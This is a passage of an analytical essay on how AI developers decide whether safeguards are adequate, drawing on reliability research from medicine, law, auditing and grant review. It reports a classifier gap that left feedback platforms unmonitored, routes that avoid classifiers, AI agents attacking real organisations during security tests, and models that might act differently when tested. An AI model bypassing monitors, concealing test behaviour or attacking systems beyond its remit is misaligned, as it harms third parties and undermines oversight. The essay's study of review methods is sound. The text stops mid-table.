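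The choice of reference matters more than the scoring. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a bounty that people apply to join, signing a non-disclosure agreement if Anthropic accepts them, and a state weapons programme will not apply. When Anthropic set the goal, it acknowledged that it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than the bounty could simulate. The UK government's AI Security Institute may also have been available as a stronger reference. Zvi concluded from the August risk report that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

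The result also compares attackers, and it provides little evidence about the safeguards. An automated system could beat the best human submission by finding a slightly more serious flaw in a strong classifier or by easily bypassing a weak one. Anthropic now has a better way to test its classifiers, but it still has to decide what result would count as adequate.

Judging safeguards against a competitor's creates another problem, because competitors can lower the standard. AiNews quotes a clause in the Preparedness Framework under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI presumably reasons that its restrictions prevent less harm once an attacker can use another developer's system. That may be true, but if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

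### Outcome criteria

An outcome criterion limits the harm or risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, comes closest to this. Signatories must define criteria for accepting each severe risk, justify them, and apply them with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests underestimated its capabilities, and that the safeguards fail because someone gets around them or switches them off.

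In engineering, a safety margin is often a ratio. A bridge with a posted limit of 20 tonnes might hold 60. The Code sets no such figure and lets developers choose their own criteria, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks. A figure would be hard to justify, which is why Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer for capability tests.

A safety case can connect test results to the remaining risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) works through one for an imaginary developer. Testers attack the safeguards and record how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many real attackers would give up at that level of effort and how much harm the rest would cause. This estimate of harm is closer to what society cares about than a list of completed steps, but it depends on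 guesses about how many attackers exist and how persistent they are, which are as uncertain as other estimates of catastrophic risk.

Outsiders may not be able to check a claim about outcomes. In 2026, Anthropic's models attacked three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic assured members of Congress that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attacks. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar objects that nobody outside the company can evaluate that assurance while Anthropic withholds the logs.

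### Eleven months without classifiers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a safeguard it had counted as working. Its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

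The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. The Next Web explains that it stopped the classifiers from blocking anything or recording what they would have blocked. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

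Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No figure reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming exercises, where an attacker could most easily have hidden misuse. Even if a random 30 of the 378 transcripts contain no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could contain some, at 95% confidence. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 detecting the dangerous conversations.

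Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Anthropic assumes that someone building a weapon would need help repeatedly over several weeks. Zvi disagrees because an attacker who already has most of the necessary skills might be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve.

The disclosure changed a rating that Anthropic had already published. In February, it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It now says that the risk at that time was "low", and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that the new assessment is low but not negligible. (Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

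Raising the rating without evidence of harm was reasonable, because a gap in safeguards is a risk even if nobody exploits it. Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about. But without a definition of "low", nobody can say whether an eleven-month gap should have raised the rating by one grade, by two or not at all.

### Which criterion would have exposed the gap?

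A process criterion such as "classifiers check requests in real time" would not have exposed the gap, because the classifiers were running on other traffic. The criterion would have needed to cover every route to the model and list any approved exceptions. Someone would then have had to test each route, for example by sending a harmless message that the classifiers should always block. On the feedback platforms, that message would have gone through, which would have revealed the gap.

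Another check would be numerical, even though the overall verdict on the safeguards is not. Anthropic could have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked. The difference would have averaged about 400,000 a day, which would have revealed a problem without anyone having to read the exchanges.

The bug-bounty comparison tested how well the classifiers worked when they were on, so it could not have found the problem, however strong the attackers were. Zvi suspects that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have found a way to avoid them instead of defeating them.

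An estimate of the remaining risk might not have exposed the gap either. Anthropic's February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a safety case written by the same people would probably have left them out. An estimate based only on tests of the classifiers could then have been badly wrong. Suppose that the classifiers block 99% of the dangerous requests that reach them, but 5% of dangerous requests arrive by a route without classifiers. The share that gets through is

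0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

which is six times what a test of the classifiers would suggest. Raising the block rate to 99.9% would only reduce it to about 5.1%. And an attacker who knew about the open route would use it every time.

Counting detected incidents would have been worse. The setting also turned off the record of suspicious requests, so the feedback platforms would have shown no incidents for eleven months, just like a route that nobody had tried to misuse.

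The EU Code's safety margin might have led to a more accurate rating, because a developer that had to allow for someone switching off a safeguard would have had a reason to rate the risk "low" from the beginning. The margin would not have located the gap itself. A check on coverage was the most likely way to do that, but a margin gives some protection against gaps that nobody has found.

### Safety cases before training continues

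Developers usually assess safeguards before they release a model, but a model can also do harm while they are still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training.

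OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted to carry out smaller runs and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It started the run on 28 August. In September, OpenAI proposed making such pauses a general rule, under which developers would need a safety case to continue a frontier training run.

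The four parts of the claim differ in this setting. The safeguards have to contain the model as well as stop outside attackers, and the harm could be an attack on another company or damage to the systems that train later models. The time limit is also much shorter, because a model changes throughout its training and an argument that was sound for one version may not apply to the version that exists a few days later. The developer would have to renew the case at set points during the run, or whenever a test showed an unexpected jump in ability.

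The evidence is also harder to get. Before a large run, the developer can only test smaller or earlier models and assume that the next one will be similar. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limit of its analysis that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and Zvi shares this concern. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the larger model, tests on smaller ones won't reveal it. Stopping at intervals limits how far the developer can go before finding out, but it doesn't remove the problem.

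The proposal's main advantage is that it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which the debate before the Challenger launch did not do. A worried researcher with no figures would not have to win the argument, because the run would stay paused until its supporters made their case. For that to work, someone must be able to reject the case. Requiring "more evidence" is too weak a standard for this, because one more favourable test would meet it. The developer would have to state before the pause which results would allow the run to continue and which would end it.

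## Do written criteria and rubrics make reviewers agree, and agree correctly?

A decision criterion sets out, before anyone has seen the evidence, which findings would lead to which verdict. For example, a developer might state in advance which results would end a training run. Such criteria usually make reviewers agree more, though often by less than the people who wrote them hope, and reviewers who apply the same criterion can all make the same mistake. Lawyers, doctors and auditors have studied both effects for decades.

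### The price of tighter wording

The legal scholar Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, split the precision of a rule into three properties. A rule is transparent if its readers all understand the words in the same way, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its writer wanted. He used the example of a rule for when airline pilots must retire. The writer wants to ground pilots when the risk of an accident outweighs the cost of replacing them, and could choose among three wordings:

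| Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft who... | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| has passed their 60th birthday | Everyone applies it identically | It grounds safe pilots over 60 and may leave unsafe younger ones flying |
| poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident" | It is short and seems close to the writer's aim | Examiners will interpret it differently |
| falls into any of the listed combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | It is objective and may be accurate | It is laborious to apply |

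Examiners are less likely to misread a precise rule than a vague one, but by following it faithfully they repeat any mistake its writer made. Diver writes that greater transparency may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication".

Some invented figures show how far agreement and correctness can diverge. Suppose that 20 of 100 pilots are unsafe, and that 25 are over 60, including 12 of the unsafe ones. The age rule grounds 13 safe pilots and leaves 8 unsafe ones flying. It gives the right result in 79 cases, and every examiner makes the same 21 mistakes. Now suppose that examiners who apply the "unreasonable risk" rule each get 85 cases right, with their mistakes scattered at random. Two of them will agree in only

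0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75%

of cases. The vague rule produces more correct decisions, while the precise one produces perfect agreement.

Diver doubted that a compromise could avoid this problem. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 makes the rule vague again. An exemption for anyone who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors, such as age, alertness and skill, to "unreasonable risk" achieves little unless the writer also explains what each one means and how much it counts. A developer that explained "significantly help" with a list of things to consider would have the same problem.

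He also suggested measuring the three properties by asking a sample of readers to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with each other measures transparency, their agreement with the writer's intended answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. In a safety review, transparency amounts to reproducibility and congruence to correctness. Much of the research on written criteria has measured only reproducibility.

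In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, whose content is worked out before people act, from standards, whose content an adjudicator works out afterwards. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they are worth writing when people will apply them often. If detailed criteria take an extra 200 hours to write and save 20 hours per review, they make up that time after ten reviews.

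By that reasoning, a developer that assesses only a few models a year could defend a vague threshold. Diver likewise expected standards for granting licences to be vaguer than prohibitions, because an official who grants a licence has to predict complicated future conduct. A developer judging a new model has a similar task. But neither argument covers a reviewer whose employer wants a particular answer. If a developer decides what a threshold means only after the tests, the people deciding already know which reading would let the company release its model.

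Vague wording can also hide a disagreement. Diver expected committees to favour open-ended rules because members with different values find them easier to agree on. If a safety framework uses "significantly" because its writers could not agree on anything more specific, reviewers have to resolve the disagreement themselves.

### Rating medical trials

People who review medical research have to judge whether a trial's result is trustworthy, since no instrument can measure that. Many use RoB 2 ("RoB" stands for "risk of bias"), a tool from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Reviewers answer set questions in five areas, such as whether the researchers assigned treatments at random, and then rate the result as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The developers' paper, *RoB 2*, lists the merely moderate reliability of such ratings among the reasons for revising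 an earlier version.

Reviewers still agreed poorly when they used the revised tool. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people apply it independently to 70 trials. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.16 for the overall rating. The four reviewers agreed most on the randomisation process (0.45) and least on whether departures from the assigned treatment had distorted the result (0.04). They attributed their difficulties mainly to unfamiliar medical topics, new terminology and the phrasing of the questions.

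Splitting a judgment into parts makes each part easier but gives reviewers more places to disagree, which may partly explain why they disagree on the overall rating. That rating is generally at least as bad as the rating for the worst area, so a disagreement in any one area can change it. If two reviewers agreed 90% of the time in each of five areas, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five in only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of trials.

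Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) then tried adding written instructions, in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*. Four raters working on a review of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis practised on five trials, discussed the results and wrote down how to answer each of the tool's questions for that subject.

| Stage | Kappa for the overall rating |
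|---|---|
| Practice on five trials, before the instructions | −0.15 |
| First five trials, with the instructions | 0.11 |
| Remaining 11 trials, with the instructions | 0.42 |

The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The practice and the writing of the instructions took about 40 hours, and each rating then took just over two hours less, so it would take about 19 ratings to recover that time. This is Kaplow's calculation with real figures, although some of the saving probably came from practice rather than the instructions.

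Practice may also explain some of the rise in kappa, because no comparison group kept rating without the instructions. Five trials are also too few for a reliable baseline. Even so, the improvement is large enough to encourage a developer with a settled team and a recurring question. The instructions covered only one medical topic, though, and a kappa of 0.42 still leaves plenty of disagreement. Minozzi and colleagues measured only agreement, so the instructions might have led all four raters to the same wrong answers.

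Reviewers also have to follow the instructions. Minozzi et al. (2022) checked how published reviews used RoB 2 and found that many rated each study as a whole instead of rating each outcome separately as instructed. Weaker reviews were more likely to do this.

### Grading a body of evidence

GRADE is a system for rating all the evidence on a medical question as high, moderate, low or very low quality. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues compared GRADE with unaided judgment. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the group behind GRADE completed two training exercises. For each of 16 outcomes, they first recorded an overall impression of the evidence and then worked through the GRADE criteria.

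| Raters | Reliability of first impressions | Reliability with GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GRADE group members | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Without the criteria, the specialists agreed no better than the students. Expertise alone did not give them a common standard, so a developer takes a risk if it relies on the shared instincts of its senior staff. Reliability rose further, to between 0.74 and 0.84, with three or four raters. It did not improve when pairs of raters discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating.

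The experiment probably flatters GRADE a little. Everyone used the criteria on their second look at the evidence, when they knew it better, and many of the researchers had an interest in the system. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, got much weaker results when they used GRADE in ordinary work. Two experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in each of three large reviews:

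| What they rated | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder injuries | Hip fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of results | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | – | 0.06 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | – | 0.18 |

The figures are kappas. A dash means that one reviewer gave the same rating every time, which makes kappa impossible to calculate.

The reviewers had rough numerical cutoffs for judging consistency but usually not for judging precision. For consistency, they relied on a statistic for how much the trials' results vary. They generally treated a value above 50% as inconsistent and one below 20% as consistent, and used their judgment in between. In GRADE, precision means whether an estimate is exact enough to support a decision, which depends on how large an effect would matter to patients. Reviewers don't normally set that threshold beforehand, and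 for some conditions doctors have no accepted figure. Without this equivalent of materiality, two experts looking at the same numbers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Hartling and colleagues concluded that it was "critical" to set the threshold in advance for each outcome.

*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* cites research in which precision was one of the criteria that raters applied most consistently, while they struggled to judge whether evidence about one group of patients or one outcome applied to another. Consistency on precision probably varies because some teams had agreed on a threshold and others had not.

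Hartling's team also disagreed about when to use "low" and when to use "very low". Some reviewers gave "low" whenever any evidence existed, even a single study, and kept "very low" for cases with none. The default rule didn't cover this, and one sentence written beforehand would have fixed it.

### What makes a question easy to agree on

An older version of Cochrane's tool shows the pattern more clearly, because researchers have compared how different review teams rated the same trials on each item. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* gives these kappas for trials of physical therapy:

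| Item | What the reviewer decides | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | Could the people enrolling patients foresee who would get which treatment? | 0.82 |
| Random sequence | Did the researchers use a truly random method? | 0.69 |
| Selective reporting | Did they leave out results they had planned to report? | 0.45 |
| Incomplete data | Could the missing results have distorted the findings? | 0.37 |
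| Blinding of patients and staff | Could knowing the treatment have distorted the findings? | −0.04 |

A reviewer can usually answer the first two questions by finding a sentence in the published paper. For the last two, the reviewer has to imagine how the trial would have turned out under different conditions. Each extra step of inference gives two people another chance to part ways. (The last figure may exaggerate the disagreement if nearly every trial got the same rating.)

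Anchored descriptions, which tie each grade to something a reviewer can observe, remove some of these steps. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* credits such rules with helping to produce higher kappas on several items than earlier researchers had found. If a trial used envelopes to conceal which treatment came next, the raters accepted them only if the trial report described them as sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed, and otherwise marked the item "unclear". This rule has the drawback Diver described, because a careful trial whose report doesn't mention that the envelopes were opaque gets the same mark as a sloppy one.

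Training also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the wording. The raters in the GRADE experiment had both training and criteria, and the cannabis team wrote its instructions during a training exercise. People who argue over five practice cases learn how their colleagues interpret particular words, and only some of that ends up in the document. New reviewers who get only the document may therefore agree less well than the team that wrote it.

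An AI developer might ask reviewers whether any volunteer completed the procedure without an expert's help, which is like the question about envelopes. Reviewers will probably agree on the answer. But the threshold is about whether a real attacker would be significantly more likely to succeed, which is like the question about missing data. If the developer asks only the first question, any agreement will be about the wrong question. It would do better to ask both and record where reviewers move from observation to inference.

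### Grant applications

Research funders use much looser criteria than RoB 2. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied four Norwegian funders and analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications. Three of the funders use the same headings: excellence, impact and implementation. Reviewers score applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. Its average at each funder was between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Earlier studies found figures of only 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the number of reviewers whose average score would reach 0.75:

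*k* = 3 × (1 − *r*) / *r*

Averaging out individual reviewers' quirks takes six reviewers when *r* = 0.37 and 15 when *r* = 0.17. If reviewers of safety cases are no more reliable than this, the two executives who sign Anthropic's risk reports are far too few.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, while 24.1% depended on the application and 55.2% was unexplained. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The researchers think clearer criteria and more structured reviews are more promising than trying to change reviewers' behaviour, but they expect only incremental gains from such criteria and reviews.

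They also argue that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers who are too alike may miss the same faults. This is a good reason to collect independent opinions before a decision, but a much weaker reason to accept a final verdict that depends on who was on duty.

Reliability also depends on which cases the researchers include. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies that found poor reliability had covered only a narrow range, such as the top 18% of applications, and that reliability was about 0.6 over the full range. Suppose that real differences in quality have a variance of 1.5 and reviewers' errors a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. If only close competitors remain and the variance in quality shrinks to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, even though the reviewers' errors are no larger. A developer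 could easily make its review look reliable by testing it on models that are obviously harmless or obviously dangerous, but the same reviewers will be less reliable on the cases that matter, which are those near the threshold.

### Predicting violence

Researchers can check clinicians' predictions about whether a psychiatric patient will become violent against what later happens. Clinicians' unaided judgment is better than guessing, but not by much. *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) found that 53% of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent became violent, compared with 36% of a matched group. For women, the predictions were no better than chance.

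One alternative is an actuarial tool, which uses a fixed formula to turn a fixed set of facts into a score. Two assessors who read the same file should get nearly the same score. But if a patient announces a detailed plan to kill a neighbour and the formula has no item for this, the score does not change.

Structured professional judgment keeps the written criteria but drops the formula. With the HCR-20, a widely used guide, the assessor rates 20 risk factors against written descriptions, then decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The assessor may give one factor decisive weight. This lets assessors account for unforeseen threats, but two assessors can reach different overall ratings from the same factor ratings.

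That last step can improve predictions. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003), in *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, studied 100 patients after their release and found that the final judgments predicted violence even after accounting for the scores on the 20 factors. But Yang, Wong and Coid (2010), in *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction*, compared nine tools of both kinds across many studies and found that they all predicted violence about equally well, with moderate accuracy.

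Moderately accurate tools still make many mistakes. In a review of 73 samples, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) found that 41% of people classed as moderate or high risk by violence risk assessment tools went on to offend violently, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. Assessors who agreed perfectly on who was moderate or high risk would still have been wrong about most of those people. AI developers have no comparable follow-up data, so they cannot learn from outcomes whether the final step in their reasoning adds information or only noise.

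### When a checklist hides the fraud

Written criteria have worked less well for auditors. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, Karen Pincus (1989) had auditors assess a case with fraud and a case without. Those given a questionnaire listing warning signs considered a wider and more uniform set of signs than those without it. The questionnaire made little difference to how auditors assessed the honest company, but auditors without it did better on the fraudulent one.

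*The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (Asare and Wright, 2004) found something similar in an experiment with 69 auditors and a case based on a real fraud. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors who started from a standard list of audit procedures designed less effective tests for the fraud than those who did not.

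Dilution is one plausible explanation. Suppose that a checklist has 40 items and a company shows only three of them: the chief executive's bonus depends on this year's sales, sales jumped in the last week of December, and the shipping records for that week are missing. An auditor who ticks "no" 37 times may feel reassured, while one working without a checklist is more likely to notice that the three facts together suggest fraud. A checklist also encourages people to stop looking once they have completed it, and managers who know what is on it can design their fraud to avoid its items.

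The checklist in Asare and Wright's experiment might lower auditors' fraud-risk ratings for honest companies as much as for fraudulent ones, which would make auditors less strict but no worse at telling the two apart. Their experiment can't rule this out because it included only a fraudulent company. Pincus's experiment included both kinds, and her results suggest that the questionnaire did make auditors worse at telling them apart.

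Later experiments indicate that the design of the aid matters. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared a checklist, a statistical model and an expert system, a program that led auditors through the reasoning. Auditors who used the expert system better distinguished levels of fraud risk. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, asked some auditors to assess managers' attitudes, opportunities and incentives separately before judging the overall risk. This made them more sensitive to cues about opportunity and incentive when those cues pointed to a low risk, but not when they pointed to a high one.

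A safety review resembles the fraud case. Dangerous models are rare, the evidence against one may be two or three facts that matter only in combination, and a capable model might behave differently if it recognises a test. Written criteria that help reviewers agree on ordinary models could make them worse at spotting a dangerous one. A developer could reduce this risk by having reviewers write down an overall impression before they open the checklist, then explain any difference between that impression and the checklist result. The GRADE experiment collected first impressions in this way, though only for comparison.

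### Rubrics for AI safety frameworks

A rubric is a scoring guide that splits a judgment into dimensions and describes each grade in words. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes one for outsiders to use on developers' frameworks. It has seven criteria, 21 indicators and grades from A to F. The paper argues that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that grading is ultimately a job for governments, with help from academics and civil society.

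In a footnote, they also suggest combining the grades by multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that excellent scores on two of them can't make up for a terrible score on the third. Multiplication achieves that, but it also stops the weights from affecting the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's total. Using the weights as exponents would work better. The mistake is minor, but it shows that a rubric can include a judgment about what matters most that has no effect on the result.

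Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, went on to score the frameworks of 12 companies. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, and they used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, a weight and a score on a scale with seven points:

| Score | Short description |
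|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed |
| 50% | Moderately addressed |
| 75% | Well addressed |
| 90% | Addressed excellently |
| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

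Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Several companies described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and Meta scored 75% for this. But none stated a limit that combined an outcome's severity with its likelihood, and almost none scored anything for seeking outside advice on what the limit should be.

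One researcher on Stelling and colleagues' team scored three of the four dimensions, and a second scored the other one. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This process was careful, but it didn't measure reproducibility, because the two reviewers had already seen the first researcher's scores and reasons, which tends to make people agree. Stelling and colleagues give no kappa or similar figure in their account of the method and its limitations. They acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about the boundary between "partially" and "moderately", and they published the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers can check them.

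The result on risk tolerance is among the most trustworthy because it relies mostly on missing content. Two people who search a document for a maximum acceptable probability will nearly always agree about whether it contains one. The rankings are more fragile, with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. There are 65 criteria, so raising the score on one of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 percentage points to the total. Three such changes in Google DeepMind's favour would reverse the order.

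Other raters reverse this order. AI Lab Watch, which also scores developers on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they assessed only what the frameworks commit companies to, while other raters also counted safety research and published test results.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a good score doesn't guarantee good safety. They checked whether a company had described a process, but not whether the process was any good, so a company could score well for defining thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. A company could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the test results it had committed to share in its framework. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The team disclosed this, but independent scores would have been more reassuring.

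### Language models as graders

Grading 12 frameworks on 65 criteria took more than 100,000 words of explanation. A language model could do the same work in minutes, and developers already use models to grade other models' answers. Two projects by OpenAI researchers in 2025 tested how well model grading works when experts write the rubric.

*PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, developed with the papers' authors, divide the task into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best automated grader scored 0.83 out of 1 against human experts on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) uses criteria written by doctors to grade answers to medical questions. A model's grades matched doctors' grades better than the average doctor's did in five of the seven areas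 examined.

Today's models are much stronger and may grade more accurately. But the results for both rubrics came from splitting a broad judgment into small questions, such as whether an answer advised someone to call an ambulance. In the medical research, people also agree best on questions that require few steps of inference. These results do not show that a model can judge whether a safety case is strong enough.

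Agreement between automated graders is also weak evidence that their verdicts are correct. If a developer runs the same model ten times on the same file, it may well get ten identical verdicts and a kappa close to 1. But the runs share the same training and blind spots, so they are closer to one reviewer than to ten. The problem is worse when a company's model grades that company's next model, since the two may share weaknesses.

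Automated graders make it easy to test how well grading distinguishes between similar files. A developer could have a model grade 500 pairs of nearly identical files overnight, a task few human experts would accept.

People still have to check the grader's work. Staff who read only flagged files, such as the transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 picked out for Anthropic, can count the grader's false alarms but not its misses. To estimate the misses, they would also have to read a random sample of the files that the grader passed.

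## Does requiring a counter-argument improve the judgment?

A required counter-argument is a written case against the proposed verdict that someone must produce and answer before sign-off. Its purpose is to bring out facts that no written criterion covers, such as the few warning signs that an auditor may overlook while working through a checklist. Experiments show that arguing against a view usually makes people less sure of it, but there is much less evidence that it makes them more accurate. When reviewers objected to Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company revised its arguments but kept its verdict.

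### Who makes the objection?

| Who objects | How it should help | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, against their own view | They look for evidence they would otherwise skip | They also decide whether the objection succeeds |
| A colleague assigned to object (a devil's advocate) | Finding faults is the colleague's job, so criticism carries little social cost | Everyone knows the colleague may not mean it |
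| A colleague who really disagrees | They have their own reasons and keep pressing them | Nobody can schedule a sincere dissenter, and managers can overrule one |
| An outside body | It doesn't depend on the company's approval and may know different things | It sees only what the company shows it |

Reviewers need a prompt such as a required counter-argument because they tend to stop looking once they have an explanation that sounds right. Journal of Accountancy's *Biases jeopardize audit quality* describes research in which even experienced auditors failed to seek more evidence when a client's explanation seemed plausible.

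People don't always weigh objections fairly. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, but use the time to look for refutations and end up judging those arguments weaker. A reviewer who has to answer a counter-argument may do the same, and the long answer will look diligent to anyone who reads the file.

### Arguing against oneself

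*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports the two classic experiments. In one, people with firm views on a social issue evaluated new evidence about it. In the other, people tested an impression of someone's personality. In both experiments, having participants consider the opposite possibility corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

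A safety reviewer could apply this by asking whether they would trust a test as much if it had given the opposite result. A reviewer who accepts the test without question when a model fails a dangerous task, but would have demanded a rerun if it had succeeded, is applying two standards. Telling reviewers to be objective wouldn't reveal this, because most people already think they are.

Auditors respond to counter-arguments too. In *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) showed auditors an unusual change in a company's gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the direct costs of what it sold, and suggested a possible cause other than an accounting error. Auditors who explained in writing how that cause could be right came to believe it more, and those who wrote a counter-explanation came to believe it less. Heiman (1990), in *Auditors' Assessments of the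 Likelihood of Error Explanations in Analytical Review*, likewise found that auditors thought a proposed cause less likely after considering alternatives.

Staff who draft risk reports at AI developers spend weeks explaining why a model is safe, and writing these explanations may by itself make them more confident that it is.

Koonce also had auditors do both tasks, in different orders. She had expected the first task to have more influence, but the results weakly suggested that the second did. If so, auditors should explain first and argue against the explanation afterwards. She said others needed to replicate this finding. If it holds, the answer to a required counter-argument could have more influence than the counter-argument itself, because the answer normally comes last. A developer could guard against this by letting the objector reply to the answer.

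The effects can be small. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on people who rated a supplier after starting from a favourable figure. Those who considered the opposite put the likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, against 74% for those who did not. The difference, about 0.3 standard deviations, was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Ratings of the supplier's service did not differ significantly.

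Asking for more counter-arguments can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been foreseeable, apparently because they found it hard to think of so many. A reviewer who struggles to list ten objections might similarly conclude that the case against the verdict is weak.

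### More accurate or only more doubtful?

Most of these experiments measured how far people's beliefs moved, not how well they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways considering the opposite might work. People may settle on a position between the two views, or they may become less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would help people who had started out too extreme, but it would also pull people away from a correct view.

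Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that reviewers judge files on dangerous and harmless models, with and without a required counter-argument:

| Share of files rated "threshold reached" | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
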